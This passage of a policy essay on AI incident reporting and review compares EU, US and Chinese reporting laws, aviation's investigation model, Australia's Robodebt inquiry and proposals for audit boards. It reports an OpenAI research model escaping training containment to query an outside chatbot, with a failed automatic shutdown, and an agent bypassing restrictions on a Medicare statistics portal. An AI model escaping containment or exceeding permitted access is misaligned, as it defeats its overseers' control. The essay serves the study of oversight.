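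US rules for automated cars set a much lower threshold for reporting. Under a 2021 federal order, amended in 2025, companies must report certain crashes within five days, including those that kill someone or send them to hospital. The automated system only has to have been on at or shortly before the impact, so nobody has to decide first whether it caused the crash. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, publishes much of the data, although companies can ask it to withhold business secrets. A company can still leave the most important fact out of its report, as Cruise did.

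### China

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) surveyed governments in July 2025 and found that only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI. Under China's 2023 measures, a company that offers generative AI to the public must remove illegal content when it finds it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also keep records and report if it finds someone using the service for illegal activities.

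Broader Chinese rules on cybersecurity incidents followed in November 2025. They cover software defects as well as attacks, so an AI failure could qualify if it does enough damage, for example by leaking more than a million people's personal data or causing a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Operators must report an incident within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. Within 30 days of dealing with the incident, they must submit a second report on its causes, who was responsible and what lessons they learned. China's cybersecurity law also requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months, the same minimum as the AI Act.

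A four-hour deadline helps officials contain an attack, but it is too short to find out why a model failed, so the second report is more useful for a review after harm. A single wrong decision about someone's care would probably not reach the reporting thresholds, however serious its effects.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
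| EU, high-risk systems | A serious incident, including one death or serious injury | 2, 10 or 15 days | A national authority, or the AI Office for some systems | No duty to publish the report |
| EU, models with systemic risk | A serious incident, or a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | The AI Office | No duty to publish the report |
| California | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety agency in imminent danger | An anonymised annual summary |
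| New York | The same definition as California | 72 hours | The Department of Financial Services | An annual report |
| China, cybersecurity incidents | An incident above a set level of damage | 1 to 4 hours for most operators | The cyberspace regulator, police or a sector regulator | No general duty to publish the report |

### What a company can leave out

Of these laws, the EU's high-risk rules come closest to covering the brother's case. Their main weakness is that an event counts as a serious incident only if the system led to the harm, so a supplier can decline to report a death by saying its software didn't cause it. The rule on suspicion helps in fatal cases, but a supplier that never looks into a death may never suspect anything. A better rule would follow the American one for cars and require suppliers to report any death or serious injury that occurs soon after a high-risk system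 was used in deciding the person's care. The investigation would then determine causation.

A company also has to learn of an incident before it can report it. TNW notes that neither OpenAI nor the AI Office detected the takeover of the German wiki, and outsiders also revealed the RubyGems incident. Two of the laws let people outside the company alert the authorities. Anyone can complain to a national authority under Article 85 of the AI Act, and California must let members of the public report critical safety incidents. These routes matter more to the brother than the supplier's deadline, but to use them he would have to know that AI was involved.

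Regulators need a way to check the reports they receive. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, complains that the most demanding duties for general-purpose models rest on what companies declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. The 2026 regulation gives the AI Office strong powers over a system, such as a chatbot, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can enter offices in the EU, question staff, order access to the system and require the company to keep all relevant data. An order to keep data could have saved the spring model, but only if somebody had told the AI Office in time. If the council's supplier had rented its model from another firm, a national authority would usually handle the case instead.

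None of these laws requires the regulator to publish what it learns about the cause of a particular incident. When the AI Office finds that a system it supervises has broken the Act, it must publish its decision, including the company's name and any penalty. But an investigation might find a dangerous fault without finding a breach, and the next buyer would then learn no more about the fault than they would from a confidential settlement. A short public account of the cause would reveal few trade secrets, though regulators would sometimes have to delay it until companies had fixed the fault.

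### Burden and overlap

Companies complain that the duties are unclear and expensive, and often duplicate other laws. The EU largely accepted this when it postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament and Council said that delays in technical standards and national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

This is a good reason to delay design requirements, but a weak reason to delay incident reports. A supplier doesn't need a technical standard to tell an authority that someone has died. Lawmakers could have let the definition of high-risk apply early for Article 73 alone. Their stated reasons don't explain why they didn't, and the loss of working incident reports may have been a side effect of where the definition appears in the law.

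The complaint that reporting duties overlap is stronger. If hackers interfere with an AI system in a hospital and expose patients' records, the hospital may have to send an early warning under EU cybersecurity law within 24 hours and notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. The manufacturer may also have to report any injury under medical device law. A small company could spend the first days after an accident writing reports instead of preserving evidence.

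The AI Act already removes some of this duplication. Under Article 73, manufacturers of AI medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law covers deaths and injuries. A similar exception applies to providers in Annex III areas who already have equivalent reporting duties. The 2026 regulation goes further by letting the Commission limit certain requirements, including those on logging, where product safety law gives at least equal protection. The AI Act's reporting deadlines of two, ten and 15 days also match those that medical device manufacturers already work to.

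Companies also worry that reports will expose secrets, or that a firm that looks hard for problems will have more to report than one that doesn't. Arnold and Llerena take the second worry seriously because, if only a risk assessment can trigger a report and the law sets no minimum standard for it, a company can avoid reporting by doing the assessment badly or not at all. They suggest minimum standards, confidential handling and, for some information, anonymous or combined reports. If a full report would interfere with an urgent repair, they would ask for a simple notice first and the details later.

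## Who should carry out the review, and with what powers?

Under the AI Act's reporting rules, the first people to investigate the woman's death would work for the company that made the software. They would know where to look, but finding the software at fault might harm their employer. A regulator, a private auditor or a standing investigation board could investigate instead. A standing board is a permanent public body that investigates accidents but does not write or enforce the rules.

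| Reviewer | Independence | Expertise | Access | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | None | Usually the best on its own system | Everything it kept | Its own staff and files, but not its customers' |
| Regulator | Independent of the company, but not of its own earlier decisions | Broad, but often thin on AI | Whatever the law lets it demand | Strong, usually with penalties for refusal |
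| Private auditor | Depends on who chooses and pays | Often excellent | Whatever the company agrees to | None |
| Standing board | Independent of both the company and the regulator | Good, if it has permanent specialist staff | Whatever the law lets it demand | Strong for evidence, but it can only recommend changes |

A reviewer can hire experts and get access from a cooperative company, but only the law can give it the power to compel cooperation. That power matters most when the company has something to hide. METR, for example, had no such power at OpenAI.

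### A company reviews its own near miss

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model was working on a training task that should have had no internet access. It found a gap in the restrictions and sent a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's incident report, says a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff took another two and a half hours to stop the run by hand.

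OpenAI paused training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and decided not to resume training the model involved. On 18 November it described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarises the changes. OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers of its network. A central control can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers' own code has no way to stop it. The output also stops if the central control fails.

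The review was good in several respects. OpenAI investigated an event that apparently hurt nobody, published an embarrassing detail about the failed shutdown, and fixed more than the original gap. An outside body would have struggled to do all this in two months.

Outsiders can compare the September and November versions of OpenAI's account, and the chatbot's operator may have its own record of the question. But outsiders cannot check when the alert went off, why the shutdown failed, whether the monitoring missed other escapes, or whether the 35-second stop works as OpenAI says.

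OpenAI also decides which incidents to make public. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the voluntary process the company announced that month. Any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI says it will report straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but complex cases take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details. If staff disagree about whether to publish, an internal safety group decides, according to 日本時事新聞. Employees who disagree with the decision can appeal to senior leadership.

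These deadlines are an improvement, since the oldest of the six incidents happened the previous October, about 11 months before the public heard of it. But OpenAI can drop them whenever it wants. TechSpot also mentions an OpenAI agent that bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, which the authorities did not learn about until September.

An investigator also needs employees who feel free to talk. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but other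 employees may now hesitate to speak to an investigator.

### How aviation divides the work

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates airline crashes, rather than the airline itself. The airline must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident and preserve the wreckage, recorders and related records until the NTSB takes or releases them. The NTSB works out what happened and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone, rewrite a rule or ground an aircraft. A separate regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), writes the rules, certifies aircraft and can ground them.

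The regulator and investigator are separate because the regulator may have contributed to the harm. The NTSB began in 1967 with ties to the Department of Transportation, and Congress made it fully independent in 1975 so that it could criticise the department freely. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Other countries led the investigations, but the NTSB took part and urged the FAA to change how it assessed manufacturers' assumptions about pilots' reactions. The FAA would have found that criticism awkward to make because it had certified the aircraft.

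NTSB investigators can enter an accident scene and inspect any related records, processes and facilities. The board can also issue subpoenas, which are orders to give evidence or produce documents, and ask a federal court to enforce them. Trade secrecy limits what the board may publish much more than what it may examine. The board can publish a trade secret to protect health and safety, normally after letting the owner comment. Such access would have helped the claimants who spent years arguing over whether their experts could see a program.

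Airlines and manufacturers usually take part in NTSB investigations because they understand their own equipment, which is why an Uber manager could join the Tempe investigation. People who represent claimants or insurers cannot take part, and neither can lawyers. This arrangement brings in expertise, but it also gives companies a chance to influence technical work from which bereaved families are excluded.

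Under international aviation rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. US law accordingly bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports in lawsuits for damages. In practice, the bar covers the board's analysis and its finding of probable cause, but both sides can generally use the separate factual reports its staff write. The theory, which is plausible but hard to test, is that engineers and pilots will speak more openly if their words are less likely to decide a lawsuit.

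Aviation also has a safe channel for reporting near misses. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, collects confidential reports from them and other aviation staff. If someone reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty. AI researchers who want to report near misses would probably welcome similar protections.

### Does the model fit AI?

Ortega argues for copying parts of this system. He considers aviation, nuclear power, research on dangerous organisms and advanced AI all "security-critical", because the worst accidents in each could kill thousands of people within months. He concludes that rules that work in the older fields are promising templates for AI. Under his proposal, which has no legal force, an agency could test a system extensively, demand technical documents and get some access to the model's internals. He thinks the internal access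 would mainly speed up the other tests, because current tools cannot reliably identify a model's reasons from its internals.

Similar worst cases are a weak reason to copy aviation's method of investigation, since fields with similar risks can need very different kinds of evidence. A better reason is that AI companies, like airlines, hold most of the evidence and have a lot to lose from it. Ortega departs from the aviation model by letting the agency that investigates an incident order companies to change their practices. Orders would be faster than recommendations, but if an earlier order contributed to an accident, the agency would have to investigate its own decision.

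A national AI board would also face far more cases than the NTSB, which has roughly 400 staff and handles about 1,300 US civil aviation accidents a year. The caseworker in the invented case approves about 15,000 recommendations a year. If 100 such caseworkers used the software and one recommendation in 10,000 led to serious harm, this product alone would produce 150 cases a year.

An AI board would therefore have to choose its cases, as the NTSB does with road crashes. Around 40,000 people die on US roads each year, and the NTSB investigates only a small selection of crashes that may teach something new. An AI board might take the first death involving a new kind of agent, or one council case that resembled 50 others. This would work for learning lessons, but most families would still have to go elsewhere.

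AI products also change much faster than aircraft. An airliner may fly for 25 years, so a report that takes two years can still protect its passengers. The NTSB took 20 months to report on the Uber crash, and the council's supplier could replace its model several times in that period. An AI board would need to preserve the model within days and publish early warnings within weeks. Its findings about management would stay useful for longer, because another council may still be giving its caseworkers sixty files a day after the model is obsolete.

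A more serious problem is that AI systems have no common recorder. Airliners carry recorders that investigators know how to read, but AI companies may log different events in different formats, and some may log almost nothing. Lawmakers would first have to require suitable records, though the board's early investigations could show which ones were missing.

Victims also want someone to answer for what happened. No-blame investigations are easier to accept in aviation because families can get compensation another way. On most international flights, an airline must pay damages of up to about $200,000 for a passenger's death whether or not it was at fault, and often more if it cannot show that it wasn't. The brother has no such guarantee, so an AI board that kept all its findings out of court could leave him worse off than if he had sued and obtained the evidence himself.

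The NTSB's distinction between facts and conclusions is a reasonable compromise. The board could give the brother and the council the same logs, test results and replay data, but keep its opinion on the cause out of the lawsuit. A court would then decide who was liable. Prosecutors can act separately, as they did in the Uber case, where the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Someone also needs the power to stop a dangerous system while the board investigates. The FAA has this power in aviation. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that only seven had binding requirements on stopping a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system could restart. Preservation is especially important for a later review because an emergency shutdown can destroy evidence.

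Perez also studied 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. Two language models from different laboratories coded the incidents independently, using rules fixed in advance. Both models could still make the same mistakes, so the exact percentage is somewhat uncertain.

### What compulsory powers uncovered in Australia

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering benefit payments, involved no machine learning. From 2015, the government compared the earnings that people on benefits had declared each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the two did not match, the system often divided the annual income by 26 and used the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

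Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. The system would average their income to A$1,000 a fortnight, including for the 13 fortnights in which they earned nothing, and could bill them for some of the benefits. They would then have to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

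Several reviewers had a chance to stop the scheme early. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department kept averaging and did not appeal, so there was no higher ruling for others to rely on. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, published a critical report that year but did not settle whether averaging was lawful. Officials then cited the report to defend the scheme. A Senate committee later asked for the government's legal advice, but ministers refused to provide it.

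In November 2019, a court case forced the government to concede that one woman's debt was unlawful. The case established that the method was wrong, but not who had known this or when.

A royal commission, a temporary public inquiry, began investigating this in 2022. It could compel people to testify and hand over documents, and those who refused could face prison. Witnesses generally had to answer even if the answer might incriminate them, but courts could not use their answers against them. The commission heard more than 100 witnesses and reported in July 2023.

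The commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. The proposal that went to ministers omitted this problem, and officials later misled the ombudsman. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful, but the department never had the draft finalised. The commission also examined a review that the department had commissioned from the consultancy PwC for nearly A$1 million, for which PwC never delivered a final report.

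These discoveries are strong evidence for compulsory powers, because the earlier reviewers had depended heavily on what the department chose to give them. The ombudsman already had legal powers to demand information but relied mainly on cooperation. A new board would therefore need both compulsory powers and the will to use them.

The commission did not follow the no-blame model. It criticised officials by name and referred some people to other bodies for possible action. After its hearings produced new evidence, lawyers for the victims reopened their case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. A strict separation between investigation and liability might have prevented this additional compensation.

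Robodebt is weaker evidence about how to investigate a complex model, because its formula was simple and the commission's most important discoveries were memos and emails. The commission also started nearly three years after the government conceded in court, and after a change of government. A standing board would not have to wait for ministers who wanted an inquiry. The commission recommended that the government consider a permanent body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

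### Proposals for new bodies

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a body that would set and continually update the standards for auditing AI, arguing that fixed standards go out of date too quickly. ChatGPT, for example, gained a new underlying model and the ability to handle images in less than a year, so an audit standard written for its first version would soon have missed much of what it could do. Companies can also learn test questions in advance. OpenAI had undisclosed access to many of the questions and answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI.

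The board would have auditors test the finished product and examine how a company builds its systems and whether its staff take safety seriously. Manheim and colleagues take accounting, aviation and medicines as models. In the United States, for instance, the medicines regulator inspects manufacturers and publishes the results.

This is an academic proposal with no legal force. The industry could come to control the board, a danger that Manheim and colleagues acknowledge in other fields. Different national boards could also impose conflicting standards. For the brother, the main limitation is that the board would set the rules for audits but would not investigate his sister's death. But the board could make it harder for the council's supplier to buy a worthless audit.

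Plans to place outside evaluators inside AI companies are further along. Perez reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the idea in September 2026 and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and publication.

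An evaluator who already works inside a company can start collecting evidence on the day of an incident, which is a major advantage over an investigator who has to negotiate access. But these arrangements are voluntary, so the company can end them, and evaluators who want to stay may soften their criticism.

The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. It was still a discussion draft on 4 December 2026, with one Republican backer, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in the publication Transformer. If Congress passed it, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Government evaluators would not have to please the company, but they would need scarce technical skills and protection from political pressure.

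Companies may also fear that the government will act on evidence it does not disclose. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, and Anthropic withdrew both for all users because it could not sort users by nationality. Perez notes that the government cited a way to bypass the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. The case shows why a law should require the government to give reasons that someone else can review, although the order was an export control and did not result from an embedded evaluation.

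A federal incident database would be less intrusive. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal from the Future Society, a nonprofit. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. Several think tanks and a Stanford institute supported the idea, but it was still a proposal in December 2025.

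Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objected that broad reporting rules would be burdensome and might produce little useful information. He preferred to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. He also warned that reports could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society replied that a company could use its participation to show a court that it had acted reasonably. Both could be right, since a report might help either the company or the victim in court, depending on how careful the company had been.

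The burden on companies seems a weak reason not to report deaths, which should be rare for any one product. The larger problem is that a database contains only what companies report, and the council's supplier might report only that a resident had fallen at home. Someone would still need the power to ask for the medical file, the prompt and the model.
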